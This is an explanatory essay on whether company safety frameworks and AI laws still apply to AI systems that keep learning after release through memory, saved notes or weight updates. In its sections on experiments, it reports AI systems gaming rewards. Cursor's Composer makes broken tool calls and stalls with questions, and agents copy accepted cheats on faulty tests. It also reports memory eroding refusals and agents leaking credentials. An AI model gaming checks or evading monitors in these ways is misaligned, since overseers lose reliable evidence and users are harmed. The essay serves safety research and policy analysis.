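# Do frontier safety frameworks and AI laws cover systems that learn after release?

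## What it means for an AI system to learn after release

For the purposes of safety rules, continual learning is lasting change in an AI system's behaviour that comes from its experience after release. A chat assistant that remembers a user's allergies is a mild example. A coding model that its maker retrains several times a day on users' reactions is a much stronger one. Most AI safety duties are written on the assumption that the system people use is the same one the developer trained, tested and released.

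Four kinds of rules depend on that assumption. Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which companies that build the most capable models set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond to the results. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets requirements for AI systems and, separately, for the general-purpose models inside them. Some US states have laws for the developers of the largest models. Liability rules determine who pays when a system causes harm.

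### Weights, training and release

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are networks of simple units. Each connection between two units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences the other. The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful outputs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) describes the model's knowledge at the end of this process as a snapshot of its weights. Developers then train the model further so that it behaves appropriately. All of this happens before release, and a user who tells a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights by doing so.

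In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez describes the usual order of AI development as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies change their models after release, but in separate steps. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and swap it in. Between swaps, users and evaluators deal with the same model weights.

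Much of the paperwork for a released model depends on its weights staying the same. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating a compressed model while it is in use, notes that a released model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Each of these refers to one exact set of weights, so the main cost of letting the model learn in use is "not GPU time; it is loss of certification".

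There is also a technical reason to freeze a model. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Barez adds that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same weights as everything else it has learned, so it can forget its safety training as well as its skills.

People use more than the network, though. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) defines a model as "a computational construct that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs", and a system as one or more models, an interface and the configuration that connects them. In a commercial chatbot, the system also includes saved memory, tools, the developer's standing instructions and safeguards such as output filters. Transformer notes that when Claude brings up a fact from an earlier conversation, it gets the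 fact from a separate database, much as it would open an attached file. Saving that fact changes the system, and may change the answer the user gets, without changing the model.

### Three levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen if it has the same range of likely answers to a given question no matter who asks or when. They use z for everything inside the system that can vary (past inputs, memories, weights). After turn t of session s, the state is z(s,t), and the system draws its answer to an input x from the probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a frozen system, the state keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on x. In a learning system, the distribution for the same x can differ next week or in another user's copy. Pacchiardi and colleagues then sort learning systems by which part of the state changes.

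In-context learning lasts only for one session. As text accumulates in the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once, earlier turns affect later answers.

In storage-based learning, the system's weights stay the same, but it can write to an outside store and consult it later. Examples include chatbot memory, agents that edit their own files, and the saved packages of instructions that Anthropic calls agent skills. An agent is a system that can act on its surroundings, for instance by running programs.

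Parameter-based learning makes lasting changes to a system's own parameters after release, in response to experience. Changes to the weights are the obvious example, but Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to an agent's architecture.

A single product can combine all three. In-context learning is individual by nature, but a provider can keep stores and weight updates separate for each user or pool them for everyone. If it keeps them separate, one release becomes many systems, each changing separately.

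Some techniques resemble more than one type of learning. S&P Global (2026) described research by the chipmaker Nvidia on End-to-End Test-Time Training, in which a model updates its weights while it reads. This is parameter-based learning because the weights change, but if the system discarded the new weights at the end of the session, it would have more in common with in-context learning. A rule's coverage may depend only on what changes or only on how long the change lasts.

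### Does memory count?

In Barez's January essay, continual learning means changing a model's weights. This excludes memory and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Barez argues that the distinction matters because someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

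Many people share this stricter usage. Transformer compares an assistant with memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. S&P Global says much of what people describe as learning in today's products is better understood as "conditioning on the prompt". The online essay *When Memories Get Good* describes notes and saved memories as only "prosaic" continual learning, and says the "true" kind updates parameters while the model runs.

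Pacchiardi and colleagues count storage as learning, as do Subramani and Arike in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a series of essays on safety. Subramani and Arike call an agent a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", whether to its weights, context window, memory banks, tools or the program that runs the model. They treat how well an agent learns as a matter of degree, and rate current agents as very weak learners.

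Barez also co-wrote the May paper. The main concern in both texts is that test results from release may no longer describe a system that keeps learning. The January essay limits this concern to changes in the weights, and treats memory separately because a stored document is much easier to remove than a change to the weights. The May paper applies it to systems whose behaviour adapts to experience, which can happen through saved information while the weights stay fixed.

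Tests before release cannot cover everything that a system's memory may later hold. The model's response to any given text is fixed at release, so in principle a thorough enough test would cover it. But nobody can test every text, and a memory store built up over months of work contains things that did not exist on release day. *Learning on the Job* (2026) shows the effect of memory on a small scale. An agent with frozen weights met each task four times and stored lessons from a verdict or a correction. It failed some tasks at first and then passed them every time. The gains came only on repeats. On first attempts, the agent did no better than it did without memory, even when its store already held lessons from most of the other tasks. The feedback was also perfectly reliable, which real feedback is not.

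The benchmark's consistency score was designed for a system that stays the same, so an agent that learns between attempts looks unreliable. The score is the chance that k attempts, picked from the four, all succeed. An agent that fails a task once and then passes it three times scores 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2, 0.25 for k = 3 and 0 for k = 4.

Safety duties mostly depend on whether a system still behaves as it did when tested, so the broad usage suits them better. From here on, continual learning means any lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience after release, wherever the change is stored. This excludes learning that ends with the session, which Pacchiardi and colleagues include. The drawback is that the term covers both a saved nickname and a retrained network. *RADE* (2026), a November paper on running language models safely, warns that the demands people group under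 "continual learning" operate on different timescales, and that changing the weights is not the right way to meet all of them. The mechanism therefore needs to be named each time. Barez's distinction still matters wherever a rule requires a developer to correct or withdraw something.

### What products do in late 2026

AI systems commonly learn within a session, and many now also store information for later ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer memory, and coding agents keep lessons in text files such as CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* (2026) describes this as the faster half of continual learning, which is arriving piece by piece. Systems save useful memories, analyse records of their own use and revise their instructions, often with a person approving each change. These methods are fairly cheap, and people can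 inspect and reverse them. Many teams will adopt them without calling them continual learning. Continually updating a model's weights is harder, partly because it requires more trust.

The clearest commercial example of weight updates comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company retrains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 points, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it scores on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training on this score teaches the model to show a suggestion only when there is at least a 25% chance that the user will accept it.

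The method mathematically requires data from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users to collect the next batch. This makes deployment part of training. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The three wrote that most other providers bring out new models only as named releases every few months.

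Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its agent for writing and editing code. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), the company gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, turns them into reward signals, and uses those signals to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the updated model on its own test suites and deploys it if the scores hold up. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In comparisons on live users, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

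Some of the changes were unwelcome. Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on hard tasks to avoid a bad score, because Cursor was discarding those examples. It also began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward.

Although Composer is a specialist model, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding. The live comparisons covered the older Composer 1.5, so they do not prove that later versions update at the same pace.

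No comparable public account exists for the big general-purpose assistants. In January, eleven months ago, Barez wrote that deployed models such as Claude and GPT-4 learn nothing from their conversations, and judged continual learning at scale to be "pretty far by AI timelines". An essay from early 2026, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, also reports that no frontier model could then update its weights from use. The closest exception is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), Musk announced a version in February that would improve weekly from real-world use and feedback. That could mean new weights or new instructions around the old ones, and a vendor's blog post about a post on X is weak evidence for either. For others, continual learning is still a goal. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward),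 has co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as the two explain in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

### Four test cases

The same four examples will serve to test every rule.

Case A is a chat assistant that remembers facts about a user and their preferences, such as a job title, a dietary rule or a liking for short answers. Products like this are already widely used.

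Case B is an agent that saves notes and scripts for months and then completes tasks it failed at release. Its weights never change. Today's coding agents can already save notes and scripts, and the frozen-weights experiment shows the effect on repeated tasks. It is much less clear how much months of accumulated notes would help an agent with unfamiliar work.

Case C is a provider that retrains one shared model every night on user interactions. Cursor's practice comes closest, though its pace is faster. Some would not call this continual learning. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, an essay from around the start of 2026, rejects the label for a company that trains its next monthly model on successful user sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases because they lack "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience". Nightly retraining is hard to classify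 because each morning's model is a new version, yet the process runs on its own and never finishes. It belongs among the cases either way, because users interact with a model that experience has changed since its last full assessment.

Case D is a system whose weights are adjusted separately for each customer. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, freezes the main network and trains a small set of extra weights, so separate versions take up little storage. Transformer reports that Google lets business customers tune Gemini in this way. But those customers start the tuning themselves, whereas in Case D it continues automatically. A start-up called Trajectory comes closer. Its pitch, in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, is for companies to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and improve them from their own usage. As of March, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor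 were only exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

Subramani and Arike classify updates by whether they stay with one user or are shared by many, and by whether a person can read them.

| Case | What changes | Who shares the change | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: assistant with memory | Saved facts and preferences | One user | Yes |
| B: agent with notes and scripts | Saved instructions and code | One user or a whole organisation | Yes, if someone has the time |
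| C: nightly retraining | Weights of one model | Every user | No |
| D: weights for each customer | A separate set of weights | One customer | No |

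## Why a test at release may not describe the system later

The argument against relying on release tests has five steps:

1. A safety assessment measures one version of a system.
2. Developers and regulators use the result as evidence about the system in use.
3. Experience after release can change what the system is able to do, or how it behaves.
4. The change can exceed the safety margin before anyone tests again.
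5. So the evidence can go out of date without anyone noticing.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that experience changes systems. The evidence that these changes can exceed a safety margin is much weaker, because most of the experiments measure ordinary office and coding work rather than dangerous skills.

### The tested version and the version in use

A snapshot assessment is a safety assessment of one fixed version of a system, and people then apply its result to the version in use. Barez gives the example of a government AI safety institute that tests a model, M, and writes a report on it. If M then learns from its users, it becomes M′, then M″, and the report describes a version no longer in use.

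Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that refuses to write malware when evaluators ask. After release, its weights update as users accept, reject or correct its work. Some users push back on refusals, many for good reasons, such as testing their own company's defences. Without any attacker involved, CodeBot gradually refuses less because giving way tends to please these users, and it learns about software exploits from security researchers doing legitimate work.

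Testers already allow for some change. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, developers test versions they have fine-tuned, and versions without the final safety training, alongside the one they plan to release. They also test models as agents, with tools and scaffolding (the program around a model that lets it plan, act and retry). *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that even a fairly small computing budget significantly improved an agent's results on hacking exercises, and it recommends that testers keep raising the budget until the results stop improving. Such a test estimates how capable skilled people could make a model. If the estimate is good, a few months of saved notes may not make the system more capable than that.

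But testers do not have what an agent will have stored after months of work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in Subramani and Arike's series, points out that testers could perhaps build an artificial memory store as large as a real one, but would struggle to imitate the chains of cause and effect inside it. In a real store, a note from March shapes a decision in April, which leads to another note in May. Testers who know the upper limit of a system's capability also still know little about how it will tend to behave after long, ordinary use.

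### Capability gained from stored experience

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, could gain from its own past attempts. The researchers used 109 tasks from four environments, such as bugs in one code repository or faulty queries on one database. The agent received the tasks in random order and made 16 parallel attempts at each, which the researchers scored before it could learn from that task. It then kept some of the attempts and their results, which it could see during later tasks.

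Without stored attempts, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. With the best method of choosing which attempts to keep, it succeeded 49.4% of the time, even though its weights had not changed. Updating the weights as well raised the rate only to 51.6%. The agent was scored on each task before practicing it, so the gain shows that lessons carried over to new tasks. In *Learning on the Job*, gains came only on repeated tasks. The difference may be that Mirtaheri and colleagues grouped tasks that share an environment, so what an agent learns about a database on one task helps it with the next.

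In *Learning on the Job*, the frontier model Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% to 39.7% on bank customer-service tasks once it could store corrections. A memory store that Sonnet 5 had built also raised the success rate of Mistral Large, a weaker model, by 22.4 percentage points. So a system can gain capability from a file that another system wrote. The paper comes from the company that makes the memory product used in the experiments. It lists "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the drawbacks of updating weights. Developers who want to avoid that cycle have a reason to store what a system learns in memory instead.

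Other tests found that agents learn poorly. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set frontier models six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, database queries and poker. They compared each system's average reward with its accumulated experience (r₁) and without it (r₀), and expressed the gain as a share of the room left for improvement:

(r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

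The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, gained 25.4%. Dedicated memory tools mostly did worse. Stored experience often hurt performance because agents held on to early mistakes or relied on facts that had changed. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

These results are closer than they seem. As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gain that Mirtaheri and colleagues found is about 29% (20.6 of a possible 71.2 points), and Sonnet 5's is about 20%. Even if gains of this size disappoint someone selling a learning agent, they would matter a great deal to a safety tester if the skill were dangerous.

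### Safety lost through stored experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a coding agent three rounds of practice on ordinary software bugs. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, saved summaries of its strategies, but its weights did not change. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. Before the practice, it refused 99.4% of the requests. With its saved strategies in view, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The baseline agent had no saved text, so some of the drop in refusals may come from having any long coding advice in view, whatever its content.

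In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, showing which past actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the successful action when it was wrong for the user or the business. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to try deep breathing. Without the histories, no model did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such histories arise in practice.

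Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested whether harmless history alone can make an agent unsafe. They first ran an email agent through 20 months of a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its safety violations accumulated, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions and asked the agent the same 40 questions with each copy. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory had answered safely and the unsafe content came from memory.

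Violations rose as the memory grew. On invented records from a medical practice and a university, memory designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These tests used questions chosen because they tended to cause violations. With randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but also rose as the memory grew.

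The team also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep their memory in text files. They gave the agents 20 routine developer jobs after filling their memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. With more notes, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. No agent flagged the problem. The size of the increase depended on the model and was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6.

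Simple chat memory, as in Case A, can also cause problems. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found a median failure rate of 97% on examples where a stored memory could lead the assistant to reinforce a user's biases, and 53% on examples where a memory could intrude on an unrelated topic.

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, so only cheating code could pass every test, and instructed them not to cheat. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file showing their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated,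 compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The other OpenAI models and two open models reacted the same way, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times and never cheated. A release test could reveal which models are susceptible if testers show each model other agents' work.

Vaid has weaker evidence that the habit lasts, which matters because continual learning means lasting change. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory causes lasting harm. But a shared file can outlast the agents that wrote it and influence any new agent that opens it.

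### Safety training no longer comes last

Safety training usually comes near the end of a model's development, and a model with fixed weights learns nothing afterwards that could undo it. In their essay, Subramani and Arike call this the "last-mover advantage" of safety measures, which continual learning removes.

Learning after release also has a different aim. Before release, a developer can drop training tasks that reward bad conduct, but afterward the job the system is doing determines what counts as success. The essay compares this to people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time.

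Shao and colleagues saw this effect when small models trained themselves on coding problems the models had invented. Their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the data contained nothing openly harmful. One remedy is more safety training after each round of learning. A provider that retrains every night, as in Case C, could add a little before each release. When Shao and colleagues tried a light version on one model, its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. A large developer could probably do better, but Chan notes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that this stage of training is too expensive to repeat in full.

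In Cases A and B, the safety training remains in the weights, but the model also reads notes saved after that training as it works. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on these notes too uncritically. When they told the coding agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself, its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovered only part of the loss.

Developers can also lose the benefit of leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, because an agent that reads and remembers can acquire it after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests this problem may be easier to manage when memory is stored as text, since a filter can check what the agent saved.

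### The safety margin

A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a measured capability and the level it judges dangerous, to allow for growth before the next assessment. If the system scores c at release and the danger level is D, the margin is D − c. It has to cover the gain from experience before the next test (g) and any amount by which the release test underestimated the system (e). The release result is safe to rely on only while

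g + e < D − c.

Suppose a developer sets the danger level at 50% success on some set of tasks, and its system scores 30%, leaving a margin of 20 points. Some companies write margins like this into their safety frameworks. A gain as large as the 20.6 points Mirtaheri and colleagues measured would exceed the margin even if the release test was perfectly accurate. Their tasks were harmless, so their result doesn't show that any real system has crossed a danger level. The hacking study is the closest evidence on a dangerous skill, but its gains came from deliberate effort to improve the agent.

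The margin also has to last until the next test. In Case A, a list of food preferences is unlikely to add much dangerous capability. In Case B, capability gains could build up for months without a new model version to prompt a test. The provider in Case C could run routine checks every night, but Chan considers current safety evaluations too expensive to run continually. Case D multiplies the number of versions. If each Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute, as Chan imagines, there would be 720,000 versions a day.

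Users could always build new agents around a fixed model, and no release test could cover every design. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this and see it as part of the same problem. The system in use could therefore differ from the tested one even before continual learning. But someone who builds a new agent knows it and can test the result, while a system that learns changes through ordinary use, without anyone deciding to change it.

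A margin on capability does not protect against a change in conduct, which can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was one small simulation, but a testing schedule that assumes slow, steady change would have suited it poorly.

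### Predicting the change

If nobody can test every version, testers could try to forecast how a system will develop. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest putting it through long periods of simulated use before release. Testers would pause its learning at intervals to measure its abilities and behaviour, then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a live system will change. The paper identifies two possible obstacles to this approach.

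One is sensitivity to small differences. Weather forecasters understand the equations well, but differences too small to measure grow until a long-range forecast is useless. If the gap between two almost identical systems doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten days of useful forecasts, since ten doublings multiply a gap by 1,024. The refund may be an example of a small event with a large effect, although Shao and colleagues do not report a rerun without it.

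Al-Tawaha and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary when they shuffled the order in which their agents encountered the stored interactions. For most memory designs, violations still rose with the amount stored, though for one design the rate fell substantially. The average risk may therefore be predictable even when changes in a single copy are not.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, and watching it settle into one reveals nothing about the others. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns. Which stored pattern it settles on depends on the pattern it starts from.

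An agent's memory could work in a similar way. An agent that has noted that refunds earn high ratings will give more refunds, and so collect more evidence for its note. Another copy of the agent that saved the refund policy early might never start giving extra refunds.

Testers can prove that a bad end state exists by finding one run that reaches it, but they can't rule out bad end states, however many runs end well. If 300 simulated runs all end well, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such runs would end badly. Among a million users, that could still mean up to about 10,000 people. The calculation also assumes that simulated use resembles real use, and an attacker would look for cases the simulations missed.

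Pacchiardi and colleagues call both obstacles plausible for AI systems, and leave it to experiments to show how common or serious they are. They also think developers may be able to avoid these obstacles through design, for example by limiting how much experience a system can accumulate or by pausing its learning when it becomes hard to predict.

### What filters and repeated tests can still catch

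In Cases A and B, the model's name and version can stay the same while its memory changes, so users may have no sign that a release test is out of date. Output filters, which check what a system produces, still offer some protection, because a filter that is separate from the model does not weaken when the model learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep such filters for clearly harmful content, such as toxic language. Chan also lists classifiers, including some that read a model's internal activity using little compute, among the tools that might still work. She adds that nobody has yet applied them to continual learning and that they are probably not enough.

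Developers calibrate these monitors on the system they tested, so the monitors may miss new kinds of failure. Many failures in these experiments also look ordinary, like a refund or a reassuring reply. To find leaked credentials, Al-Tawaha and colleagues had to search the agents' replies, the files they wrote and the logs of their tool use. The team also built a monitor that inspected the retrieved memories before the agent answered. It caught at least 97% of violations on two sets of records but raised many false alarms.

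Blocking a bad output may not stop other agents from learning from it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

Barez warns that repeated testing may teach a system that learns from the tests to pass them instead of to be safe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this by testing read-only copies of the memory, so the questions never entered it. Testers could do the same with a frozen copy of updated weights. For personal memory, though, they would need access to what the system has stored about each user.

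## When company safety frameworks require a new assessment

A developer can test frozen copies of a learning system as often as it likes, but it is obliged to reassess the system only when there is a reassessment trigger, which can be an event, a date or a measured change. The usual triggering event is the release of a new model. A system that learns through use can change a great deal without a new release, so the other triggers each company has committed to are important.

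AI companies set out their safety promises in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. The conditions that trigger a new assessment now differ considerably among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

All three frameworks deal only with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, sets a lower threshold that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Most of the failures in experiments on learning agents, such as needless refunds and leaked passwords, fall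 well short of either threshold. The triggers matter for the narrower danger that experience could make a system better at hacking or weapons design, or weaken the safeguards that keep people from misusing those skills.

### Anthropic's triggers in 2025

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two fairly concrete triggers for a new assessment. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it would run a comprehensive assessment on any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model qualified if its improvement on automated tests of risky skills was equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capability had accumulated.

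Effective compute measures an improvement in results by how much extra training computation would have produced it. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds methods that make each unit twice as effective, effective compute rises fourfold.

Both triggers applied to existing models as well as new ones, and both counted from the last comprehensive assessment, so small gains added up. A model that gained 1% in effective compute every night would have reached the fourfold mark after 140 nights, since 1.01¹⁴⁰ ≈ 4. At half that rate it would have needed 278 nights, and the six-month rule would have required an assessment first. However, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so it might not have measured gains after release.

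The six-month rule used calendar time, which required no measurement, because Anthropic had no good way to estimate how much the new techniques added. A footnote gives improved prompting and agent scaffolding as examples of techniques that accumulate. The assessment rules do not mention memory or personalization, but an agent with months of saved scripts, as in Case B, is similar to one with better scaffolding. The six months would have run out whether or not the scripts counted as scaffolding.

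After a trigger, Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and decide within about a month. If it could not show that the model was still far enough below a danger threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and apply stronger safeguards. If it could not do that, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one.

The interval was originally three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports finishing one round of tests three days late, after its teams had taken extra time to refine their methods. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In the same review, Anthropic found that tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the original policy's sixfold buffer, a safety margin measured in effective compute. With the next assessment due after a fourfold increase, that buffer would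 have left a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates because it did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise number.

### Anthropic's triggers now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026), and removed both of the old triggers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything new. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has released to the public, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports.

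A report describes the models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic waits the full six months before the next report, the latest public account of its models can be about seven months out of date. A provider that retrains every night, as in Case C, would produce more than 200 versions in that time.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research. In the second case, it has 30 days after that determination to publish.

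Both events depend on Anthropic making a determination. The policy does not schedule tests between reports to check whether a released model has become more capable. It also does not mention memory or personalization, and its rules do not address models that keep training after release. It mentions accumulating improvements only in the 2024 changelog entry, which describes the old six-month rule.

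The growth of a memory store does not fit the wording for an off-cycle analysis, because a memory store is not a model. The Risk Reports have a broader scope. In them, Anthropic has to include evidence about each model's behaviour as well as its capabilities, and any other considerations material to the risk. A careful author could discuss months of stored experience as evidence about behaviour or as another material consideration, but is not required to.

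The calendar trigger is working in practice. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, followed by one for August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misalignment as a series of claims, and learning after release would affect some of them more than others. One claim is that the training processes behind the covered models probably did not produce severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. If a model trained again after release, Anthropic would need to make that argument again. Other claims rely partly on monitoring and blocking inside the company, and these measures keep running while a model changes. The headings in the report's limitations section include sudden changes "with scale", meaning as models get larger, but none covers changes from experience.

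The longest interval is still six months, but the new policy ties what happens next less closely to the result. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, such as filters and searches for new ways around them, and this duty applies without a trigger. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice.

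Anthropic has a separate document for California, whose Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic announced this document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, and said it would meet the legal requirements while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers by capability.

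The announcement gives no date or event that would trigger a new assessment. But it includes Anthropic's proposal for a federal law that would have developers update a model's system card, the published summary of its tests, "if models are substantially modified". That wording would fit Case C better than Cases A and B, where the model itself stays the same.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to deployments, which include more than the model. The framework has two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of skill: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report, the document that sets out its protections. The framework also refers to "covered systems" but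 does not define them separately. In practice its reach depends on four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents used only inside the company;
- any significant change in the conditions under which an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding "significant new features", if the change makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable;
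- incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

The main text of the framework does not mention memory or personalization. Turning on memory for the first time could count as a significant new feature, but this would lead to only one assessment, at launch. What the system stores afterwards does not change the deployment conditions, because OpenAI has not changed anything. The agentic systems example is the most promising for Case B, since it depends on what an agent can do, regardless of how it gained that ability, but someone would still have to notice that the agent had improved.

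OpenAI's framework mentions fine-tuning explicitly, but mostly in a way that reduces the need for new assessments. According to a footnote, if OpenAI has determined that a model is below the High threshold, fine-tuned versions of it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for a single fine-tuned version, but in Cases C and D, each new version could rely on the same presumption, and nobody would be responsible for adding up the changes.

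There is another gap above the High threshold. Once a Safeguards Report covers the risks of a High model, an update is covered under the general test only if it might plausibly reach Critical. A system could learn a great deal between High and Critical without meeting that test.

Two other parts of the framework are more useful for learning systems. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. That could apply to a coding agent that refuses requests less often after months of practice, whatever caused the change.

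The framework also describes arguments that a Safeguards Report can make, including that a model cannot cause harm because the system's design leaves it without "mechanisms to persist" for long enough. An agent that keeps notes and resumes work from them has such a mechanism. If OpenAI had relied on this argument and later added persistent notes, the Safeguards Report would no longer apply, and a new assessment would be needed under the third example.

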